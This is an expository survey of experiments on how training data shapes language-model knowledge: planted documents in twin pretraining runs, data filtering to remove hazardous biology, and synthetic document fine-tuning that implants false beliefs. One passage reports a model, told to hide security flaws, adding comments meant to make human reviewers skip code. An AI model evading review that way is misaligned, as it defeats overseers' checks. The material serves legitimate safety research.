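A test like this is convincing only if it can detect interactions that exist. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore tried it on ten standard benchmarks, some of which have similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, and many other pairs also interacted. In their own experiments, the effects on other outcomes were all small and statistically insignificant. They got similar results with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

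The test takes much less compute than Hubble's interference check, which required three extra training runs, but it is less direct. An interaction that develops over thousands of updates might not appear within 100. Noise could also hide small interactions. When Bordt and Pawelczyk varied the amount of planted data, they counted a change as significant only if it exceeded a band twice as wide as the full range of scores over 2,000 updates of ordinary training.

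The test could not work for the experiment with removed passages, because by the checkpoint the model had already trained on those passages many times, and leaving them out for another 100 updates would have made no difference. The same problem would affect any experiment that removes a fact from the training data.

Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that two experiments may interact if they target similar behavior. Several false facts about one country would therefore be a harder case than the ten loosely related experiments in their run.

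### A twin for an official training run

Researchers don't need to train a control model if a developer has already released one. *Rewriting History*, a 2025 paper on altering pretraining data, describes the general method. Researchers restart training from a saved checkpoint, using an edited version of the batches that came next. They can then compare the result with the developer's own later checkpoint, which serves as the control.

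Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with the whole midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens. AI2 had released the data, the training settings, the checkpoint from before this stage and the random seed that fixed the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed that order and trained a model on the same sequence, with planted documents replacing 0.135% of the tokens. They used AI2's released run as the control, which they call the *twin*.

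Banaei and colleagues wanted to find out whether an observer can tell that a model trained on a particular document. They collected arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question site StackExchange, and grouped most of them into pairs with the same source, similar length and similar difficulty for the model before midtraining. They chose by coin flip which document in each of 7,814 pairs to plant and which to hold out. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and had at most one exposure. To check that these documents were new, the researchers searched all of the model's earlier training data for overlaps of 40 words or more.

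They measured how well a model predicts a document by its log-likelihood per token, in units called nats. A document's *gain* is its log-likelihood under the altered model minus its log-likelihood under the twin. The effect of planting is then:

effect of planting = average of (gain of planted document − gain of held-out partner)

One exposure raised the model's log-probability for a document by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, or about 2.2% more probability for each token. The planted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, but the effect was too small to identify most individual documents. With the exact twin for comparison, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the planted ones. Combining the evidence from 13 matched pairs was enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the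 planted documents.

### More exposures and different wording

Banaei and colleagues planted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The table's last column converts the effect into the average increase in each token's probability.

| Exposures | Effect (nats per token) | Increase in probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 8.4% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 17.3% |
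| 16 | 0.3281 | 38.8% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 107% |

The effect in nats was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures, with no sign of leveling off. The rows for more than one exposure are each based on about 100 pairs, except the last, which is based on only 40.

These figures are averages over whole documents, so they do not show how much the model learned about any particular fact.

One comparison suggests that much of the effect depends on the form of the planted text. Banaei and colleagues planted some papers as LaTeX, the markup language in which many scientists write, and then tested the model on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%), although the content was the same.

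### Forgetting during midtraining

Checkpoints from during midtraining show that the model forgot some of what it had learned, even though documents planted early had almost the same effect at the end as documents planted late.

Documents planted in the first 4,000 updates had an effect of 0.0843 nats per token soon after their exposure, and 21% of it remained at the end. For documents planted after update 20,000, the effect began at only 0.0217, but 82% of it remained. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so later documents changed the model less, but there was also less training left in which to forget them. These two tendencies happened to cancel out, so early and late documents ended with about the same effect. Banaei and colleagues caution that a different learning-rate schedule could give a different pattern. The shares retained are also upper bounds, because the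 first checkpoint came on average about 500 updates after an exposure, when some forgetting had already happened.

### How the effect compares with a change of seed

AI2 had also released runs of the same stage with other seeds, which used the same data in a different order. On documents that neither had trained on, two of these runs differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The average effect of a single exposure was about three times the typical difference that a change of seed made to one document. The effect was also 0.0221 when the run with the other seed was the control, so an experimenter may not need an exact twin if another run used the same data and settings.

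The altered model was also better than its twin at predicting documents that neither had trained on. The improvement was 0.0421 nats per token for held-out arXiv papers, compared with 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. About 90% of the planted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had probably become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Predictions for a planted arXiv paper improved by the same 0.042 or so, nearly two thirds of the total, plus 0.023 from training on that particular paper.

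Some of this general improvement could instead come from differences in hardware and software. AI2 used 256 GPUs for the control, while Banaei and colleagues used 16 and a different implementation of attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. The number of GPUs is an unlikely explanation, because the two official runs barely differed despite also using different numbers of GPUs. But neither used the altered run's attention code. This uncertainty should not affect the main result, because coin flips decided which documents were planted and which were held out, and a difference in software should affect both groups alike.

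If the planted papers did cause the improvement, training two developers' models on different documents of the same kind could also make the models more alike, by pushing their predictions in the same direction.

### What survived post-training

People mostly use models that have been through post-training, so an effect that disappeared during post-training could not explain much of the agreement between commercial models. Banaei and colleagues put both the altered model and its twin through AI2's post-training recipe, with the same data in the same order.

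After fine-tuning on example responses, the average effect of one exposure fell to 70% of its value at the end of midtraining. It recovered to 90% after training on preferences between responses, and was 89% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Post-training preserved the influence of the planted collection as a whole much better than that of individual documents. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32.

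### One passage in otherwise identical runs

The twin run changed thousands of documents at once. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, changed only one passage. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. There were eight random seeds, each with four runs:

- The *attested* run received a true passage about Jimmie Nicol, the drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on part of the Beatles' 1964 tour.
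- The *fabricated* run received a false passage in the same style about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles.
- The *random* run received a string of random keyboard characters.
- The twin received no passage.

Each passage was 194 tokens long and appeared once, at update 200 of 9,536, inside a longer row of text that was otherwise the same in all three altered runs. Until then, the four runs with the same seed had bit-for-bit identical weights. Speck and Shepard chose the two readable passages to change the gradient, which determines how the weights move, by almost the same amount.

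To test whether the models had learned the passages, the researchers compared how well the attested and fabricated runs predicted both. Fifty updates after the exposure, each run predicted its own passage better than the other run did, by 0.039 nats per token for the fabricated passage and 0.044 for the attested one. Both advantages appeared for all eight seeds, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. At this early stage, the models had learned the false passage about as well as the true one.

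Neither advantage was detectable at the end of training. This is good evidence that the models forgot the fabricated passage, because the experiment would probably have detected an effect of the original size. The evidence that they forgot the attested passage is weak, because results varied so much between seeds that the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.079 nats or more, and the original effect was smaller.

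By the end of training, altered runs differed from their twins even on a passage absent from their training data, by 0.052 nats in the clearest case. Comparing each altered run only with its twin would have included this general drift in the measured effect of the planted passage. Banaei and colleagues avoided the same mistake by comparing planted documents with held-out ones.

### Why changes in weights and loss don't show belief

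Speck and Shepard had planned to focus on a different measure, the *loss barrier* between an altered model and its twin. They averaged the two models' final weights in various proportions and measured how well each averaged model predicted ordinary text. If the averaged models do much worse than the original two, the barrier is high, which suggests that the original two work in different ways.

The average barrier was 0.153 for the fabricated runs, 0.146 for the attested runs and 0.145 for the random runs. The difference between the fabricated and attested runs was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.032 or more. Two twins with different seeds had an average barrier of 4.93, more than 30 times as high. The fabricated and attested runs predicted ordinary text about equally well.

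These measures cannot show whether a model accepts a claim, because the text used to calculate them mentions neither Nicol nor Harrington. A model could have learned that Harrington played for the Beatles without changing the results.

The distance between the models' weights is even less informative, because small differences between training runs tend to grow whatever caused them. An altered model's weights ended up 44% as far from its twin's as the weights of two models with different seeds are from each other, and the distance was nearly as large for random characters as for readable text. The distance also grew while memory of the passage faded. Fifty updates after the exposure, when the models had clearly learned the passages, it was only 1.4. At the end, when no such learning was detectable, it was about 235.

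The models' loss on the passage is closer to a test of learning, but it still measures how well they predict particular wording in a particular context. A test of belief would need to be more direct, such as asking the models who played piano on the Beatles' records, or comparing the probabilities they assign to "Harrington" and "Martin" as the answer. (The producer George Martin played on some of them.) Speck and Shepard did not run such a test, and a model this small might well have failed it because it lacked general ability.

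### Why one pair can't separate truth from attestation

The attested passage was true, and its subject appeared elsewhere in the training data. The full name "Jimmie Nicol" occurred four times, three of them in one article about Nicol. The fabricated passage was false, and "Gizmo Harrington" occurred nowhere else. If the models had treated the passages differently, the cause could have been truth, familiarity with the subject, or some other difference between them. The lack of a detectable difference is also hard to interpret, because these influences could have offset one another.

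Speck and Shepard registered the experiment as a comparison of true with false text, and described it as a comparison of attested with fabricated text only after seeing the results. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these two distinctions.

More seeds would not help separate truth from attestation, because every seed used the same two passages. Separating them would take at least two more kinds of passage: a false one about a subject that appears in the training data, and a true one about a subject that does not. It would also need several examples of each kind, so that the result did not depend on the details of one story. Speck and Shepard point out that testing a new pair of passages would take no more resources than running another seed and would be more useful.

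### What each design controls

| | Ten experiments in one run | OLMo 2 twin run | One changed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | AI2's model, stopped at the same point | AI2's midtraining run | A run with the same seed and no passage |
| **Held fixed** | Starting weights, other data and its order | Starting checkpoint, other data and its order; source, length and difficulty within pairs | Everything before the passage; all later data |
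| **Left uncontrolled** | Slow interactions between experiments; variation between seeds | Hardware and attention code; effects of planted documents on one another | Truth, attestation and wording, which all change together |
| **Main measure** | Varies; accuracy for planted facts | Likelihood of documents | Loss barrier, weights and loss on the passage |

Speck and Shepard had the most exact control, eliminating almost every difference between their runs, but they tested only a tiny model and two passages. Banaei and colleagues had less exact control but got a more useful answer, because their thousands of coin flips let them separate a document's effect from the effects of its topic, its difficulty and differences in software. König and colleagues would describe the weaknesses of the one-passage study as threats to *external validity* (whether a result applies to other models) and *construct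 validity* (whether the experiment measures what the researchers want to know).

The main difficulty in applying any of these results to agreement is construct validity, or whether the experiments tested the right thing. Only Bordt and Pawelczyk asked their models about planted facts, and those facts were about invented subjects. Banaei and colleagues planted mostly real documents and measured only likelihood. Speck and Shepard planted one false story that little in the training data contradicted.

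A twin run could still provide the crossed comparison between altered and control models that a study of agreement needs, but the altered model would have to train on documents that contradict well-known facts. The official runs with different seeds would be the baseline because they show how often models agree when only the order of their data differs.

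## Removing documents about a fact from the training data

To test where models got the answers they already share, researchers can delete the documents that state a fact and train a new model on the rest. Planting text shows only that models can learn an answer from particular documents.

If a model retrained without the documents can no longer answer correctly, the original model's knowledge of the fact depended on them, and so did its agreement with any other model that learned the fact from them. If the retrained model still answers correctly, the remaining text was enough. Many facts can be inferred from text that never states them. A corpus with no sentence placing Marseille on the coast would still contain ferry timetables and shipping news that mention the city. Two developers could train on sets of documents about Marseille with none in common and still get models that agree, because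 both sets describe the same city.

### Deleting the documents behind trivia questions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this experiment in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. To find the documents relevant to each question, they first used an entity linker, a program that recorded which people, places and things each document mentioned. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

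The researchers checked one such document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. The other 40% mentioned both names but contained nothing relevant to the question.

Models did better on questions that had more relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best where relevant documents were fewest, which suggests that the questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves.

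To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus. They sorted trivia questions into bands by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and picked 100 questions from each band. Then they deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models did about equally badly. The first model had mostly failed to learn these rare facts, so removing their documents could not lower accuracy much. The similar scores are therefore not evidence that the rare facts were independent of their documents.

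The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. A control model trained on C4 with a random 30% removed would have shown how much of the drop came from shorter training. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also removed much of the indirect evidence along with the explicit statements, so the experiment can't show whether the first model had relied on the statements or the indirect evidence.

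Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents relevant to each question in five corpora that different groups had collected by different methods. They ranked the questions by document count, and the rankings for every pair of corpora had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.97. Some of this correlation may come from pages that appear in several corpora. Even so, two developers who collect their data separately will probably have plenty of text about the same facts and lack text about the same other facts, so their models will tend to know and miss the same things.

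### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar and colleagues used existing data to test the hypothesis that a model favors the answer that appears most often with the subject, whatever the question asks. In their data, for example, the browser Safari appeared in the same sentence with Apple 269 times and with Google 256 times. If the hypothesis is right, this small lead should make "Apple" a more likely answer even to questions where it is wrong.

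They estimated the effect with a standard adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that answer, and Z is how often the subject and answer appear together, grouped into five bands. The term do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The formula compares cases within each band, then averages the results across bands.

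For BERT-base, an early language model, the estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points. It averaged 17.8 points over 25 BERT models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But it was 5.8 points for RoBERTa, a model with a different design that Elazar and colleagues trained on the same text. Models trained on the same text can therefore differ in how they use it.

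These estimates assume that the causal graph is right and that no unmeasured variable affects both the word counts and the model's answers. The graph must also be right about which arrows it leaves out, because a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. An unmeasured variable could be a company's fame, which might make the company appear more often with any product and also make it an easier answer for a model to produce. Elazar and colleagues call the second assumption "strong and untestable", and they left it to future work to analyze how much a violation would change their results. Retraining needs neither assumption because the experimenters set the data themselves, but they must still make sure that the deletion changes nothing else important.

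### Filtering out a whole subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about an entire subject from the training data to test whether developers could keep knowledge of a hazardous area of biology out of openly released models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a final midtraining stage.

The stricter of their two main filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The milder filter treated pretraining documents the same way, but a classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents, and 4.96% of all midtraining documents were removed. They repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered control. This avoided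 the shorter training that complicated the C4 experiment.

A model can score 46% on the standard four-option test of the subject by always choosing the longest answer. To measure the loss of knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on this version, and worse than the control on the multiple-choice version. The researchers saw no decline on tests of other knowledge, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

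A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something keeps it from using knowledge it has. Further training helps distinguish the two, since suppressed knowledge should return quickly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models' scores on the removed subject did not improve. The same training quickly restored the knowledge in models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed. The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the subject during 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the suppressed models withstood. They could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

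Slow recovery is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems, because the speed of relearning also depends on how a model's weights are arranged, even when its outputs are identical (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Recovery can also be fast, as in *DETER* (2026), where models of about 1 billion parameters trained without medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens of it to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. But text prediction is a different measure, and a model may learn a field's vocabulary long before its facts. Neither result affects the chance-level scores in *Deep Ignorance*, which were measured before any further training.

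The models' knowledge of this subject therefore depended on less than a tenth of their training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If so, removal experiments are much more useful for studying why models agree on specialist facts than why they share a tone or attitude.

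O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information by having a language model rewrite texts on the subject with errors and mixing the results into the midtraining data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the true answers. The researchers suspect that the rewritten texts familiarized the models with the field's concepts, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the test. They also suspect that errors introduced one text at a time did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

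### What filters leave behind

The main objection to removal experiments is that filters rarely catch everything, and can miss paraphrases, translations and passing mentions.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much this matters for exact wording. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and collected passages of 50 tokens that a model could complete from the first half. They then deleted those passages and trained again. (The removal test that Bordt and Pawelczyk included in their single run was a repeat of this experiment.)

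When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%. They searched the original data for a random selection of the passages that the models could still complete and found near-copies of every one. Under stricter filters, the passages still completed were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

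In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on damaged versions of a text, with some tokens replaced at random or letters switched between upper and lower case. Some models could then reproduce the original, although the training data shared no long run of tokens with it. A filter that looks for matching wording can therefore miss all the data a model needs to reproduce a text.

Short mentions in documents on other subjects are even harder to remove. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but some contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how much such fragments matter by removing medical text in two ways. One filter removed whole documents about medicine, and the other removed medical words and phrases wherever they occurred.

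When whole documents were removed, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When only words and phrases were removed, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge, since a model that was never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly whatever else it has inferred. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

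An experimenter can also work around an imperfect filter. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) describes deleting every paragraph that contains all the terms of a test fact, then adding back a known number of statements of that fact. Every model's training data then contains the same statements that the filter missed, so differences between the models come from the statements added back.

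### Piecing together a withheld fact

A filter that removed every statement of a fact would still leave indirect evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can use such evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". The data placed City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney, for example. The city was Paris, but no training example named it, and every known city in the examples was at least 2,000 km away. The researchers used five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each.

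The researchers then asked the models which city was hidden, what country it was in, and what people ate there. Across ten fine-tuned models, the right answers were consistently more likely than the same answers were when the models were asked about the other hidden cities. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the location during training. In another task, GPT-3.5 learned some mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs but failed to learn others.

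This test makes reconstruction easier than it would normally be. The models were trained on thousands of hints in nearly the same form, whereas hints in web text are scattered and varied. GPT-3.5 had also already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to match a new label to a familiar city, which is easier than recovering a fact that no training document stated.

Later work has found that models make related inferences. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to interpret later examples. It also describes experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that agreed with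 the rest of their training data than from sources that conflicted with it. If that also happens in pretraining, indirect evidence could help a model resist a planted falsehood as well as infer a fact that its training data doesn't state.

These studies added training examples to existing models. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers make a model unlearn a mathematical result and everything that leads directly to it, then see whether it can derive the result again from basic tools. A proof checker would judge the answer. The test is so far only a proposal, and it depends on unlearning methods that actually erase the material.

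The clearest evidence that models can learn without direct examples comes from grammar. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), researchers removed every sentence containing a particular construction from the training text. The models still generalized well to the missing constructions, and two architectures did about equally well. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) similarly found no consistent effect of removing direct examples, although the results varied with the construction and the architecture.

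Facts probably vary in how easily a model can infer them once the documents about them are removed. Nearly every sentence carries some evidence about grammar, and many documents contain clues about where a large city is. Very little text depends on a minor poet's date of birth, so a model that never trained on the date would have almost nothing to infer it from.

### Agreement after removal

Removing a fact does not necessarily stop models from agreeing about it. Suppose two models no longer have any information about the answer to a four-option question. If both guess evenly, they will agree 25% of the time. But if related text leads both to choose the same plausible option 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, they will agree 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). Their guess may even be right. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model guessing that the physicist Enrico Fermi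 was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian. Fermi was born there, so two models could agree on the correct answer without either having learned it.

None of these removal studies reports how often two models gave the same answer to factual questions. Liu and colleagues came closest. They checked whether the original GPT-2 XL and a model they had trained on a separate part of the same corpus could complete the passages that survived their filters. With stricter filters, these models completed a larger share of the surviving passages. After the copies were removed, the text the models still had in common mostly followed an obvious pattern.

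The *Deep Ignorance* models would allow a direct test with facts, because O'Brien and colleagues released both the filtered and the unfiltered versions. Comparing two filtered models would show whether they tend to give the same wrong answers about a subject removed from their training data. However, the two share most of their remaining training data, so they could still agree often because they were trained on the same related documents.

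## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents that assert a false claim

Most of the planted texts in the pretraining experiments did not contradict anything the models had learned from the rest of their data. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) covers the harder case, in which a trained model already gives the real-world version of a fact and the new documents contradict it.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) set out a procedure that later studies have largely kept. For example, *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) mostly followed the same steps but used a newer model to write the documents. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a tool for safety research, such as a way to expose a badly behaved model by getting it to act on a false belief. They therefore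 tuned the method to make models firmly believe false claims. Their results show how much a determined experimenter can change a model's beliefs, which may be far more than stray errors on the web do.

In this research, a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

### Writing the documents

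One of their test claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The procedure has seven steps:

1. The experimenters supply a description of a world in which the claim is true. In this world, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter.
2. They reduce the description to a few key facts, such as the oven temperature.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles.
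4. The language model turns each type into more specific ideas, such as a textbook chapter for apprentice bakers.
5. It writes several full documents for each idea.
6. It criticizes each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the description.
7. The experimenters train the model under study on the finished documents as if they were extra pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision in step 6 greatly increased adoption. In June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the language model had written its first drafts without seeing the description from step 1, so some drafts contradicted that description. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly, because much of the original benefit had come from removing contradictions between documents.

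### Testing for the claim directly

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents. They tried 12 false claims: four about events after the model's training data ended, four about earlier events, and four that were egregiously false. They used four *direct probes*, which are tests that ask for the fact itself or make the model choose between two versions of it:

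- a question with four options, one of which is the corpus version
- a question with two options, the corpus version and the world version
- an open question, where another language model judges which version the answer fits
- a comparison test, where the model reads descriptions of both worlds and reasons about which is more likely to be real

The fine-tuned models tended to give the answer from the synthetic documents on the first three tests. The comparison test was harder, and scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but recognized that gravity follows an inverse square law when it could compare the two descriptions.

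A model can even act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore" comment. When they instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added such comments, although the same claim scored close to zero on the comparison test. An adoption rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

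### Twenty-four claims of varying plausibility

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied *belief depth*, the degree to which a planted claim behaves like a fact that the model learned in pretraining. They looked at whether models use the claim in related tasks, whether they keep it under pressure, and whether their internal activations treat it as true. They sorted 24 claims into four classes:

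| Class | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
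| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge |

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly released model from Meta, and planted one claim at a time. The training data for each claim was 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without the web pages and the tag, the fine-tuned models too often brought up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

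Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that the model reads before the conversation) and used the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. They split each world description into many one-sentence edits.

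The scoring and the choice of baseline affect how to read the results. A judge model classified each answer by which version it fit, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. If 40 of 100 answers gave the corpus version, 10 gave the world version and 50 were ambiguous, the reported adoption rate would be 80%. The baseline was the unaltered model, and the researchers did not train a control model on true documents in the same format.

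The baseline matters most for events after the training cutoff. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, so the false version, in which the event never happened, was often more likely under the unaltered model too. The planted documents may therefore explain little of the high adoption rates in this class. The published list of claims in this class includes the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which did happen, perhaps because the list gives the true version by mistake.

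### Using the claim in other tasks

A model could learn to repeat "450°F" without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore set three kinds of task that never mentioned the claim. Some were practical, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others concerned consequences of the claim, such as safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries. The rest were Fermi estimates, rough calculations of an unknown quantity. One was a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

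SDF and prompted models used the corpus version in all three kinds of task, though less reliably for egregious claims, while edited models mostly did not use it. In one example, the planted claim was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the SDF model said yes and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering the effect. The edited model gave a general answer with no sign of the claim.

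The claim also carried over to other languages. All the training documents were in English, but the adoption rate was the same when the researchers translated the open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Rates for different kinds of task aren't directly comparable. In practical tasks, the judge had instructions to treat any doubtful answer as ambiguous. In questions about consequences, it counted an answer as the world version if the answer showed no trace of the claim. This makes a high rate harder to reach on those questions.

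Training a model on a false claim can also change answers that should stay the same. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used classifiers on the models' internal activations to look for such changes. A model with 3 billion parameters shifted in the expected direction on related statements, but it also shifted on control statements, which should not have changed. A model with 8 billion parameters was more stable on the control statements but did not always shift much on the related ones.

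### Arguing with the model

SDF and prompting gave similar results on these tasks, but differed when the models were challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the SDF models' adoption rate only slightly, but lowered the prompted models' rate substantially. For example, the SDF model still answered that Kansas's 2022 abortion amendment, which 59% of voters rejected, had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model corrected itself.

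In a debate test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns. SDF models mostly kept the claim and defended it with details from the synthetic documents, while prompted models often gave it up. In the published debate with the Kansas SDF model, Claude argued that such a narrow win could hardly have had immediate legal effects. Claude never mentioned the real result, so the debate tested how the model responded to arguments, not to evidence.

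Giving the model evidence worked better. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned the description of the real world, adoption of the false claim fell substantially. However, for most types of claim, a simulated search result supporting the false version moved the unaltered model about as easily. The fall therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to follow whatever document the model is given, and doesn't show that the SDF model had kept a hidden belief in the true version.

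Longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether the model accepted the false claims. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The model switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. These switches were usually toward the truth for egregious claims and toward the falsehood for more plausible ones. In one trace, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose the planted figure of 450°F.

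Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training for reasoning gives models little reason to question firmly held beliefs. If so, this result may not apply to models trained to question them.

### Looking for the claim inside the model

A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that labels statements true or false from a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard truth probe on 200 statements that put real things into categories, such as calling an airline a company. They then tested it on statements about the planted claims, and counted a success only if it labeled the synthetic documents' version true and the real-world version false.

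With both synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) and prompting, models passed the standard probe on most false claims, except the most egregious. But the prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged, so passing the probe doesn't show that a model holds a claim firmly.

In a stricter test, the researchers used what they call adversarial probes, which search for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognizing synthetic training documents.

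These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left out the planted truths, the probes identified more of the claims about events before the cutoff, which suggests that fine-tuning on synthetic documents leaves its own trace in the model.

A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on one for things being normal or typical. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have picked up on the claim being presented as unexpected.

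### How many documents, and how varied

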